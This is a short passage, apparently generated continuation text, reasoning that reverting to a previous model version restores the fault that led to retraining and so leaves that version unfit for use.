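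Going back to the previous version also brings back the fault that prompted the retraining. If that fault was serious enough to keep the model out of use before, the previous version is still unfit for use.
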